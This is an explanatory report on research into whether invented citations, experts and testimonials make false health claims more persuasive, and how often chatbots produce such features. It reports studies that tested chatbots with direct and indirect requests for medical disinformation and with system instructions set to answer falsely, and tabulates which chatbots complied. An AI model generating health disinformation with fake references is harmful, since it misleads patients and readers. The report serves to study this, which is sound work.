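# Do fabricated citations and testimonials make machine-written health falsehoods more persuasive?

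## What counts as a fabricated citation, expert or testimonial, and how is persuasion measured?

Health misinformation is false or misleading information about illness, treatment, diet or anything else that affects the body. It is much older than computers. *The Psychological Impacts and Message Features of Health Misinformation* (Schmid, Altay and Scherer, 2023) gives the example of a 1950s cigarette brand whose advertisements boasted of its popularity with doctors. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made this kind of appeal to authority easier to produce, because they can write a fluent false article and cite studies, doctors and patients that never existed. Experiments can test whether these inventions change what people believe, but the results depend heavily on what the experimenters add to the text and what they ask readers afterwards.

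A health falsehood is a claim about health that contradicts the best available evidence, whether or not its author means to deceive. Disinformation is falsehood that someone produces or spreads with intent to mislead. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, makes the same distinction and mostly avoids the term "disinformation" because intent is hard to prove. Intent makes little difference to the reader, who sees the same words whether a model invented a reference by accident or a propagandist ordered it.

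### The three features

Take an imaginary nutrient, vitamin Q, and the false claim that it cures hiccups.

A fabricated citation is a reference to a study that does not exist, or to a real study that does not contain the finding attributed to it. In "A 2019 trial in the *Annals of Hiccup Medicine* found that vitamin Q halved the length of attacks", the study is invented, since there is no such journal. Supporting the same claim with a link to a real paper on hiccups that never mentions vitamins would also count, and the citation would pass a quick check because the link opens and the title is real.

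Expert attribution means crediting a claim to a doctor, scientist or institution, named or unnamed, as in "Dr Orla Finch, a cardiologist, recommends this supplement to all her patients." The attribution is fabricated if Dr Finch does not exist, or if she exists but does not recommend it. Accurately quoting a real doctor's false claim is not fabrication.

A testimonial is a first-person account by a supposed patient, parent or clinician, which the writer offers as evidence: "I had hiccups for a year, and a week of vitamin Q ended them."

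These categories can overlap. A clinician who describes a recovery on her own ward is both giving a testimonial and speaking as an expert. The invented trial above also includes a statistic ("halved"), so if an experiment compares it with a bare claim, any difference in persuasion could come from the trial or from the statistic.

### Why readers lean on such cues

Most readers cannot check the citations, experts or testimonials in a text. Finding and understanding a clinical trial takes time and training, and readers have no way to contact an anonymous patient. They rely instead on credibility cues, the features of a text that let them judge a claim without checking it.

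*A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) sets out the usual account of how this works, the heuristic-systematic model. In systematic processing, people think carefully about the arguments. In heuristic processing, they apply a rule of thumb to an easy cue, such as "experts know best" or "argument length equals argument strength". People prefer heuristic processing because it takes less effort. They switch to systematic processing when they are less confident in a judgement than they want to be, and only if they have the time and knowledge for it. A doctor's name may give someone scrolling on a bus as much certainty about vitamin Q as they want, but a parent choosing a treatment for a child wants more.

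Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested the idea by giving people a message with either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Some of them expected to discuss the topic later. The number of arguments influenced those people, but the communicator's likability did not. Likability did influence people who expected to discuss a different topic. A later experiment, *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), varied the source's credibility. When readers thought the task was unimportant, credibility alone determined their attitudes, whether the arguments were strong or weak. When they thought it was important and the message was clear, the content determined their attitudes instead. When the message was ambiguous, the source's credibility could bias even careful reading.

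Careful thought protects readers much better against a weak argument than against a false premise that looks like a fact. A reader who weighs the evidence in an article will count an invented trial as evidence, and may give it more weight than a skimmer who never reached the reference. Readers' motives matter too. Chaiken and Ledgerwood point out that people defending a cherished view choose rules of thumb that suit it, trusting the expert who agrees with them and finding a reason to discount the one who doesn't. The same invented doctor could therefore persuade one audience but not another.

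### Five outcomes that studies often blur

"Persuasive" can mean at least five things. Suppose an article falsely claims that vitamin Q cures hiccups. Perceived credibility is how accurate or trustworthy readers rate the article, and belief is whether they now think the claim is true. Intention is whether they plan to buy the vitamin, sharing is whether they pass the article on or say they would, and behaviour is whether they take the vitamin.

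A reader can call an article well sourced and remain unconvinced. In *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence*, Hoeken (2001) had 324 people read a newspaper article on whether a cultural centre would make money, and measured separately how persuasive the evidence seemed and how far it persuaded them. People can also share a claim without believing it. Van der Linden and colleagues cite studies in which people passed on material they knew to be false because they expected social rewards, and others in which people shared things because they found them interesting or entertaining.

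The effects also tend to be smaller for measures closer to action. Van der Linden and colleagues judge that misinformation has large effects on beliefs, considerably smaller ones on attitudes (how favourably someone views a thing) and small ones on intentions. A study that finds a shift in belief therefore does not show that anyone will skip a vaccine.

Most misinformation studies measure belief, and few measure behaviour. *What do we study when we study misinformation?* (Murphy et al., 2023) reviewed 759 studies that showed people misinformation with possible real-world consequences. Belief was an outcome in 78% of them, the intention to share in 18% and offline intentions, such as planning to get vaccinated, in 11%. Under 2% measured behaviour of any kind. Only one study recorded offline behaviour, which was how fast people tapped keys in a laboratory. Fewer than 7% reported any delay between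 the misinformation and the questions, so there is little evidence on whether the effects last even a few days.

### What d and g mean

Experiments use different scales, and a standardised effect puts their results on a common one. Suppose readers rate the hiccup claim from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), and their answers have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1.5 points. If people who read the false article average 3.3 and people who read something else average 3.0, dividing the 0.3-point gap by 1.5 gives d = 0.2. The statistic g is d with a correction for small samples. With 200 readers, the correction reduces it by less than half of one per cent, so the two are interchangeable for most purposes.

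By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, puts the typical effect in psychology at about 0.4, and reports that at this size a random person from the higher-scoring group outscores a random person from the other group 61% of the time. The same calculation gives 56% for d = 0.2 and 50% for no effect.

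A small d can still matter if a falsehood reaches millions of people. Because d reflects an average, a modest value may mean that everyone changed their views slightly or that a few people changed theirs a lot.

### What a health falsehood does on its own

Measuring what a fabricated expert adds requires knowing how much health falsehoods shift belief in general. Schmid and Bauer (2025), in *Impact of Exposure to Health Misinformation on Belief in Health Misinformation*, pooled 31 effects from 14 randomised controlled trials with 18,115 participants. Each trial randomly assigned people to see misinformation or to a neutral control group. Exposure raised belief by g = 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.38), a real but small effect. This is difficult to reconcile with the consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues, which describes effects on belief as typically very large. That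 description relies on analyses of laboratory experiments and of misinformation about science in general, so Schmid and Bauer's estimate is the closer match for health claims.

The average combines longer messages, which had an effect of 0.41 (interval 0.27 to 0.55), with shorter statements, which had an effect of 0.06 (interval −0.08 to 0.20, which includes zero). This difference is probably the most useful part of the baseline for anyone worried about machine-written articles, because most experiments use very short texts, the kind that had the smaller effect. Of the studies in Murphy and colleagues' review that used text, 63% presented one or two sentences and only 13% presented a page or more.

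It is less clear why length should matter. Schmid and Bauer compared different studies, and nobody assigned length at random across them. Longer messages have room for more arguments, but also for references, quoted doctors and patients' stories. Those last three are the features this report examines, and they could partly explain the gap between 0.41 and 0.06. Alternatively, readers may take length itself as a sign of strength, as the rule of thumb predicts.

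Schmid, Altay and Scherer's review was broader, covering 64 trials with 37,552 participants and including intentions, attitudes and trust as well as belief. They also counted climate change as a health topic. In 40 of the 82 comparisons they analysed (49%), misinformation damaged at least one of the psychological precursors of healthy or environmentally friendly behaviour. Consistent with the shrinking effects described above, damage appeared in 23 of 53 comparisons for knowledge and belief, 12 of 40 for attitudes and 7 of 31 for intentions. A few comparisons showed the opposite effect. In one German trial, health workers who saw anti-vaccination material became more likely to recommend some COVID-19 vaccines. None of the 64 trials measured a health behaviour directly. The closest measures were signing an environmental petition and writing a comment under a news story.

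The 49% is the share of results that were statistically significant, meaning too large to put down easily to chance. It is not the share of falsehoods that work, because small trials can miss real effects. If every message raised belief by 0.24 and every trial had about 270 participants, roughly half of the trials would still find no significant effect. Most of the comparisons in the review had fewer than 620 participants, the minimum that Schmid, Altay and Scherer calculate is needed to detect an effect of 0.2 with a one-tailed test, which looks for a shift in only one direction.

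The review contains almost no evidence on the three features. Schmid, Altay and Scherer sorted 57 distinct messages by five tactics of science denial and found fake experts in 17 of them. But their "fake expert" category is broad and includes real people without relevant expertise, such as the signatories of a petition against climate science. Invented studies and testimonials have no separate category. Because experimenters often put several tactics into one message, the reviewers could not tell which tactic caused the damage.

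### The experiment that would answer the question

A factorial experiment can separate the effects of fabricated citations, experts and testimonials by varying each one independently. A language model first writes an article making one false claim. Researchers then prepare eight versions, covering every combination of the three features being present or absent, and randomly assign each reader to one. A ninth group reads something unrelated, which provides a baseline for measuring how much the false claim changes belief on its own.

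Adding a testimonial makes an article longer, and given the gap Schmid and Bauer found, the extra length alone might raise belief. The versions without a feature should therefore include neutral filler of the same length. The experimenters should measure the five outcomes separately, ask about belief again some weeks later, and tell every participant the truth at the end. They should also preregister the study by recording the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data. Because people have no prior opinion about vitamin Q, results from this one claim may not apply to topics such as vaccines, about which people already have many opinions.

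Then there is the question of how many readers it takes. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, built his much-used tables on that figure. The statistician Andrew Gelman works through the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). At the usual 5% threshold, 80% power requires the true effect to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, the standard error being the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For two groups of n readers, the standard error of d is about √(2/n). Setting 0.2 equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) gives

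n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.2)² = 392 readers per group, or 784 in all.

The factorial design tests each of the three features on the same readers. If 784 readers are split evenly across the eight versions, 98 to each, every feature is present for 392 people and absent for 392. The unrelated-text group needs additional readers.

Interactions take far more readers to estimate than main effects do. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. For example, a citation might add nothing once a doctor has vouched for the claim, or the two might reinforce each other. Suppose a citation raises belief by 0.1 without an expert and by 0.3 with one. The average effect and the interaction are both 0.2, but the interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is twice as large (4/√N against 2/√N, where N is the total number of readers). Halving a standard error takes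 four times the sample. Gelman adds that interactions are often only about half the size of main effects, which multiplies the required sample by four again and gives the 16 in his title. The same formula extends to the case where all three features depend on one another.

| Question | Effect to detect | Total readers for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a citation raise belief, on average? | 0.2 | 784 |
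| Does a citation add more when an expert is present? | 0.2 | 3,136 |
| The same question, with an interaction half as large | 0.1 | 12,544 |
| Does that interaction itself change when a testimonial is present? | 0.2 | 12,544 |

A study with 784 readers has about a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2 and a 10% chance of detecting one of 0.1. Statistically significant estimates are also misleading, averaging more than three times the true effect in Gelman's simulation of the 10% case.

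Small studies that detect no effect are the more common problem. Brysbaert's tables recommend 100 readers per group for an effect of 0.4. If fabricated citations raise belief by 0.2, an experiment of that size will miss the effect about seven times in ten. Even an estimate of exactly zero would have a confidence interval of roughly −0.28 to 0.28, which includes the average effect of health misinformation in Schmid and Bauer's analysis. According to Brysbaert, showing that an effect is negligible requires two groups of 430 and a test designed to establish that the effect lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

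## How readily do language models produce these features?

The factorial experiment begins with a language model writing a false health article on request. Some chatbots will do this and others refuse. A model can also fabricate a citation without being asked to, such as when it answers a sincere question about a drug by citing a trial that never took place. Researchers study deliberate production by requesting falsehoods and counting how often the model complies. To study accidental production, they ask for references and look them up.

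### False articles on request

*Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for Artificial Intelligence Vigilance* (Menz, Modi and colleagues, 2024; published online in 2023) reports an early demonstration. The researchers used one publicly available model to produce 102 blog articles about vaccines and vaping in 65 minutes. The articles contained more than 17,000 words of disinformation and targeted groups such as young parents, pregnant people and people with chronic illnesses. They included fake testimonials from patients and clinicians, and the model added scientific-looking references when the researchers asked for them. Other AI tools made 20 realistic images for the articles in under two minutes. The researchers had no specialised knowledge of how to bypass a model's safeguards.

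The model produced an article every 38 seconds on average, though the articles averaged only about 170 words. The paper calls the output "convincing", but the study didn't test it on readers. The results show that false testimonials had become very quick to write, but they aren't evidence that anyone believes them.

In a more recent study, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) put 90 prompts to each of six chatbots between 27 and 30 November 2025. They used the public versions with default settings and started a new conversation for each prompt. The prompts covered six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that alkaline diets cure cancer. Thirty asked for the falsehood directly, and sixty asked indirectly, in two styles. Two reviewers coded every answer independently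 and never disagreed. They counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.

| Chatbot (model) | Disinformation from 30 direct requests | Disinformation from 60 indirect requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 46 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 35 |
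| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 52 |

Gemini's results are the strangest. It complied with nearly every indirect request, but would have looked as safe as Claude in a test that used only direct ones. The gap between ChatGPT and Copilot is also surprising, because both ran OpenAI models from the GPT-5 family. The versions differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that protection depends a good deal on how a company sets up its chatbot, as well as on the underlying model.

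A chatbot with no failures on the 90 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, even if the prompts were a random sample of everything people might ask. They were not a random sample, since all were in English and covered only six well-known falsehoods. The results are also a year old, and safeguards can get worse as well as better. Copilot refused every direct request in the 2023 version of the test but complied with almost half in 2025, while ChatGPT and Gemini complied less often in 2025 than in 2023. In practice, the most permissive chatbot probably matters more than the average, since anyone whom Claude refuses can use another chatbot.

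Modi and colleagues scored whether each answer was false but did not count how many answers contained references, experts or testimonials. Some of the same researchers had earlier tested five models configured to answer health questions falsely, in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025). The false answers came with fake citations from real medical journals, according to Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025).

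### References to studies that do not exist

Accidental fabrication is much better measured for citations than for doctors or patients, probably because anyone can look up a reference. Because a language model writes by predicting likely words, a reference it produces from memory can have a plausible title and a real journal even though no such paper exists. Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, found that an early model, ChatGPT-3.5, had invented 47% of 115 medical references.

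Newer models still fabricate citations. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. They looked for every title in four bibliographic databases. Of 24,518 responses, 55% named a paper that none of the databases contained. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35%. Rates for individual models ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98% for Ministral 3B, a very small model, so the overall figure depends heavily on which models the researchers included.

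Claude Opus 4.8's fabrication rate is low partly because it declined to answer 52% of the time. It invented 21% of the references it did supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13%. Declining is reasonable for a model that cannot look anything up, but only two of the 26 models did so often.

The test may have been harder than ordinary use. For 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a fabrication that Topaz and colleagues had previously found in print, so there may have been no suitable real paper to name. Those passages came from a wider audit of open-access biomedical papers, in which the group flagged thousands of suspected fabrications, including 18 of the 30 references in one paper on urinary surgery. Accidental fabrications can therefore end up in the scientific literature, where they might mislead people and other AI systems.

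For *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), Seifi and Seyfi tested three chatbots on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with conditions such as stroke and brain injury. In March 2026 they asked each chatbot for ten recent papers on each of ten topics. They switched web search off and told the models not to fabricate anything. Of the 300 references, 85 (28%) were entirely made up. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%.

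These averages combine topics with very different rates, so a rate from one specialty is a poor guide to the rate in another. Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on raised pressure in the skull and nine of its ten on bleeding from a burst aneurysm. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found similar variation within single models on questions about rosacea, a skin condition. The share of invented references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

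Many other references are to real papers but get details wrong. When the models in Topaz and colleagues' test named a real paper with a working identifier, they listed its authors correctly only 52% of the time. When they got the list wrong, they usually named the first author correctly and invented the rest. A reader can still find such a paper, but this is harder when the identifier is wrong. One model gave the exact title of a heart study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

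### What web search changed

A chatbot that can search the web can copy a reference from a page instead of composing one from memory. Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini for references to guidelines on 25 ear, nose and throat topics. The two versions with search were more accurate than the four without, but even for the most accurate, ChatGPT-4.1 with search, only 51% of references were correct in every detail. Many of the errors were small mistakes in a DOI, the code that identifies a paper online, but changing the last digit of a DOI can lead to a completely different paper.

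Some search-based chatbots rarely invent references. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) asked nine chatbots six typical patient questions about surgery in August 2025 and checked 1,249 references. Five of the chatbots invented none. One of the five was Grok 4, which invented half of its references in Seifi and Seyfi's test with search off. The two tests used different questions, so search may not explain the whole difference.

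The other four chatbots in the surgery study gave references only when the researchers asked for them, and all four invented some. The share of invented references was 2% for ChatGPT-5, 10% and 25% for two modes of DeepSeek, and 34% for Grok 3. These chatbots may have answered from memory and added references afterwards, but Sidhu and colleagues did not test that. The highest rates each come from fewer than 30 references, and the study also counted irrelevant references as invented.

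The advantage of search was already visible in 2024. Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* that ChatGPT invented 70% of its citations, while Perplexity, a chatbot built around search, invented 3%. The librarians who ran the study collected their data in August and September 2024, so the ChatGPT figure doesn't show how current versions perform.

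Web search does not guarantee that a model's links are real. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten search-enabled systems answering questions about finance, science and technology. Between 3% and 13% of the links did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, which suggests that the pages never existed. Google's "deep research" agent, which searches in many steps and gave an average of 113 links per question, had the highest rate. OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5%, so a long report with many links doesn't have to be as unreliable as Google's.

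On healthcare and medicine questions, Rao and colleagues found that 17% of links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to open, compared with 7% for GPT-5.1 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those figures include real pages that have since disappeared.

Models connected directly to scientific databases also rarely invented citations. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three models ten biomedical search tools, including PubMed, and set them unsolved research questions. Of the 4,863 citations they produced, about 35 (0.7%) did not exist. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because it included temporary server failures as missing papers, an error that could occur in any automated link check.

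### Real studies that do not support the claim

Web search does much more to stop models from inventing sources than to stop them from citing real papers for things the papers do not contain. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) provided early evidence of this. Models without web access gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with search invented no links, but nearly half of its answers contained at least one statement that its sources did not support.

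*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the later version of that study, covered seven models and 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. The figure for whole answers is higher because an answer with even one unsupported statement is not fully supported.

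In Jeong's study, 99.3% of the citations existed, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim they were cited for. One model gave a roughly correct figure, that mRNA vaccines remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, but cited an ophthalmology paper that never mentions a vaccine. Jeong suggests, only as a hypothesis about readers, that such a citation may be more dangerous than an obvious fake because the link works.

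The 15.9% figure is uncertain. One of the three models under test judged whether each paper supported its claim, working mostly from the title and abstract. A second model put the rate at 10.6%, and people without medical expertise who checked a sample flagged even fewer cases. The questions were also unsolved, so fully supportive papers may be hard to find. Even the lowest model estimate is about fifteen times the rate of invented citations, so only a very large error in the judging would reverse the conclusion.

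Consumer search tools also credit claims to real sources that do not contain them. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, Microsoft's Copilot did this in 52 of its 540 responses (9.6%) to questions about dietary supplements. Most of those claims were about a supplement's effect on health. More often, Copilot repeated what its sources said without evaluating it, including misleading claims from unreliable websites. Such a citation is accurate, so checking it would only confirm that the website makes the claim.

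Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 made more claims than GPT-4o in its cited answers and hallucinated at a similar rate, so it made more errors in total. The citation format requested also strongly affected the results. People make these mistakes too, and the same study found clinical guidelines that cite papers for claims the papers do not support.

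Models do better when they have to quote their sources. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), every quotation Claude Opus 5 gave to support its clinical claims matched the source word for word. Three smaller models failed to attach an exact quotation to more than 40% of their claims. An exact quotation can still be irrelevant to the claim beside it, but a reader can see that without finding the paper.

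None of these rates measures how often chatbots produce health falsehoods. As the vaccine example shows, a model can attach a useless citation to a claim that is roughly true. There is usually no sound study that supports a false claim, so a model that gives references for one has to invent a study, misrepresent a real one or cite bad research. Better search tools may therefore lead models to cite fewer invented papers for false claims, but more real papers that don't support them.

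## Do scientific references make a false health claim more believable?

Scientific references make a false health claim seem more credible. In the best set of experiments, crediting a falsehood to scientists and their studies instead of to activists raised readers' ratings by about 0.4 standard deviations. It is less clear that readers come to believe the claim itself. Most experiments also combine references with other features, such as a professor's name or a table of numbers, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the references.

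### Scientists against activists

*Misplaced trust* (O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracín, 2021) reports four preregistered experiments with American adults. For the first, the researchers invented the Valza virus, so nobody had an opinion about it beforehand. They gave 532 people an article claiming that a government laboratory had created the virus and that officials had covered this up. About half of the readers, chosen at random, saw a version that cited scientists at prominent universities and described the laboratory studies that supposedly proved the claim. The rest saw a version in which activists made the accusation.

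Readers then said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the article was strong, probably true, credible, convincing and plausible, and that it contained meaningful information. The average of the six ratings was 3.79 (SD 0.73) for the scientists' version and 3.38 (SD 1.06) for the activists' version. Because the two standard deviations differ, the calculation of d pools them, weighting each by its group's size minus one:

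pooled SD = √((260 × 0.73² + 270 × 1.06²) / 530) = 0.91

d = (3.79 − 3.38) / 0.91 = 0.45

The other three experiments produced similar effects.

| Experiment | Readers | False claim | Belief, citing scientists | Belief, citing activists | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 532 | A laboratory created a virus | 3.79 | 3.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 472 | A laboratory created a virus | 3.52 | 3.08 | 0.43 |
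| 3 | 605 | Genetically modified food causes tumours | 3.72 | 3.33 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 382 | Genetically modified food causes tumours | 3.67 | 3.12 | 0.51 |

O'Brien and colleagues estimated a pooled effect of g = 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.52). The consistency across experiments is reassuring, especially since only the second used a sample matched to the US population.

The pooled effect is nearly twice the 0.24 that Schmid and Bauer found for exposure to health misinformation, but O'Brien and colleagues had no neutral group, so their result is the difference between two versions of a falsehood. For comparison, *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis in which seeing a statement a second time made it seem truer by about 0.50.

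### Readers who trust science

The first three experiments also measured how much each reader trusted science. The table gives the estimated belief of readers one standard deviation above ("high") and below ("low") the average for trust.

| Experiment | High trust, citing scientists | High trust, citing activists | Low trust, citing scientists | Low trust, citing activists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
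| 1 | 3.77 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.59 | 2.98 | 3.96 | 3.77 |

In Experiment 1, readers who trusted science were a full point more sceptical of the virus story than readers who distrusted science when activists told it, but the gap almost vanished when scientists told it. The scientific content removed the protection that trust in science had given readers against the falsehood. The gap similarly fell from 0.49 to 0.07 in Experiment 2, but it only about halved in Experiment 3, on modified food, from 0.79 to 0.37. Across the three experiments, scientific content raised belief by 0.50 among high-trust readers and by 0.06 among low-trust readers, though the true effect for low-trust readers could easily be zero.

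In every row of the table, readers with high trust in science believed the false article less than readers with low trust did, whichever sources it cited, although the gap was sometimes tiny. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that distrusting science would protect people from false health claims.

The pattern also appeared when readers decided whether to share the article. In Experiment 1, participants voted on whether to email it to students in an online current-events class. Among high-trust readers, an estimated 76% voted yes when the article cited scientists and 59% when it cited activists. Around 90% of low-trust readers voted yes in both cases. In Experiment 3, the difference among high-trust readers was larger (78% against 49%). In Experiment 2, scientific content increased votes to share overall, but the researchers did not detect a different effect for people with more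 trust.

There are reasons to doubt the explanation based on trust. Readers answered the trust questions after reading the article, so the article may have influenced their answers. Careless respondents could also produce much of the pattern, because agreement counted as distrust on five of the eight trust items. Someone who ticked "strongly agree" for everything would appear to distrust science, with a trust score of 2.5, one standard deviation below the average in Experiment 1, but would also give either article the maximum score for belief. A simple attention check removed some careless respondents from Experiments 1 and 2, but a survey error left Experiment 3 without a usable check. In the nationally matched sample of Experiment 2, the interaction between trust and scientific content was less than half as large as in Experiment 1.

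### A retracted study and a reminder to think critically

Experiment 3 used text from real websites that claim genetically modified food causes tumours. The scientific versions referred to rodent studies, including a 2012 paper that a journal published and later retracted. That paper did report tumours, so citing it is not fabrication in the sense used here. The effect (0.39) was still close to the effects for the invented virus research (0.45 and 0.43), as one would expect if readers don't check whether cited studies exist or have been retracted.

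The researchers also gave readers a quiz on scientific method. One question asked which evidence would best support the claim that a vibrating dumbbell builds "incredible strength", and the right answer was a comparison with people who used ordinary dumbbells. High scorers believed the false articles less in all three experiments. In Experiment 3, however, scientific content raised belief more among high scorers than among low scorers. A follow-up analysis traced this to the version that described the retracted experiment in detail. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people who know to look for peer-reviewed experimental evidence found it there and had no way of knowing about the retraction. But they had not predicted the result, and it did not appear in the other experiments, so it may be a fluke.

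In Experiment 4, the researchers tried to change how people read by giving them a writing task before one of the articles on modified food. One group listed three occasions when people needed to think for themselves instead of blindly trusting the media or other sources, another listed three ways science had benefited humanity, and a control group listed three interesting landscapes. Among the 382 people who passed the attention check, belief averaged 3.23 after the critical-thinking task, 3.40 after the task about science's benefits and 3.54 after the landscape task.

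The critical-thinking task lowered belief by 0.31 points compared with the control task, or about 0.28 standard deviations. That is a little over half of the 0.55 points that scientific content added in the same experiment. This is a good result for a minute or two of writing, but the task did not detectably work better against the scientific version than against the activist one. It seems to have made people more sceptical in general. None of the four experiments included an accurate article, so they cannot show whether the task would also make people doubt true health information.

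Listing three benefits of science had no significant effect on belief, and there was no sign that it made the scientific version more persuasive. This was the only attempt in the four experiments to raise trust in science and measure the effect. Such a short task may do little to change a lifelong attitude, so the result doesn't rule out the trust explanation, but the evidence for that explanation is still correlational.

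### Invented statistics about vaccines and food

Kuru and Zhang (2026), in *Alternative science against the corrupt elites*, tested a different way of making false claims about familiar topics look scientific. In January 2024, they showed 794 adults in Singapore a false message about either COVID-19 vaccines or genetically modified food. Another 106 people read about the rules of baseball. The plain messages used everyday language and gave no evidence. The pseudoscientific ones had a formal tone, a structured argument, a table of invented statistics and a mistaken conclusion about cause and effect. Some messages of each kind also ended with a paragraph, partly in capital letters, accusing the media and drug companies of censorship.

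Without the censorship paragraph, the pseudoscientific messages scored 0.09 higher than the plain ones on a credibility scale from 0 to 1 (d = 0.38), or about half a point on the seven-point scale that participants filled in. Readers found the plain falsehoods less credible than the baseball text (d = −0.45), but rated the pseudoscientific falsehoods about as credible as the baseball text.

Accusations of censorship reduced credibility, contrary to what Kuru and Zhang expected. They also conclude that the accusations may reduce the credibility that pseudoscientific content adds, but their averages only weakly support this. Pseudoscientific content added roughly 0.06 to credibility when a message included the accusation and 0.09 when it did not, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size.

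Most of the credibility gain came from the vaccine messages, yet those messages caused no detectable change in how risky people thought the vaccines were or in whether they intended to get one. Each vaccine group had only about 100 people, so the study could easily have missed a shift of 0.2. Even so, people seem able to rate a false vaccine message as more credible without changing their plans.

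Compared with the baseball group, people who read the pseudoscientific message about modified food, without the censorship paragraph, saw such food as riskier (d = 0.57) and were less willing to eat it (d = −0.50). The plain version did not significantly change either answer. These tests compared each false message with the baseball group and not with the other false message, so they don't show whether the invented statistics made the difference. The effects of the two messages may not differ reliably, even though only one message had significant effects.

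The results probably differed between topics because most people had already decided what they thought about COVID-19 vaccines by 2024. Kuru and Zhang also point to Singaporeans' high trust in public institutions. In a country where people trust health authorities less, the same messages might do more damage.

These readers were also more careful than most people scrolling through a feed. According to the appendix by Kuru and Zhang, the analysis included 900 of 2,070 survey attempts. Most of the others gave up or failed an attention check. Between 82% and 98% of the people who saw the invented statistics correctly recalled that their message had contained numbers, so most had not overlooked them. The study doesn't show how distracted readers would react.

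Kuru and Zhang also found a result that resembles the odd one in Experiment 3 of *Misplaced trust*. People who were confident in their ability with numbers responded more to the pseudoscientific vaccine message, and saw vaccines as riskier after reading it, but only when the message didn't allege censorship. The researchers call this finding provisional because the effect, a three-way interaction in a sample of 397 people, was small and the study had limited power.

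### How much of the effect comes from the reference?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of citations. In the work by O'Brien and colleagues, the scientific version contained references to studies, but it also had scientists, prestigious universities and technical concepts. The comparison version had activists, who may have put some readers off. If so, part of the 0.43 difference reflects readers' reaction to activists, and the difference would be smaller if the comparison article cited nobody. Kuru and Zhang did use a comparison message with no evidence, but their pseudoscientific version changed the tone, argument and numbers all at once. They argue that false statistics rarely appear in chatty prose, but accept that changing these features together means they can't tell which one mattered.

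In *The illusion of credibility*, Hämmerli, Beisbart and colleagues took real social media posts promoting pseudoscience about health, evolution and climate change, and added or removed scientific-looking features, such as a statistical graph added to a homeopathy post. Their 660 American participants compared the altered posts with posts containing genuine science and rated how scientific each one looked. The results supported the idea that pseudoscience benefits from looking like science. However, the experiment changed several features together and did not measure belief. The researchers dropped a question about credibility because, in a preparatory survey, people who rated a post as more scientific also tended to rate it as more credible (a correlation of 0.78).

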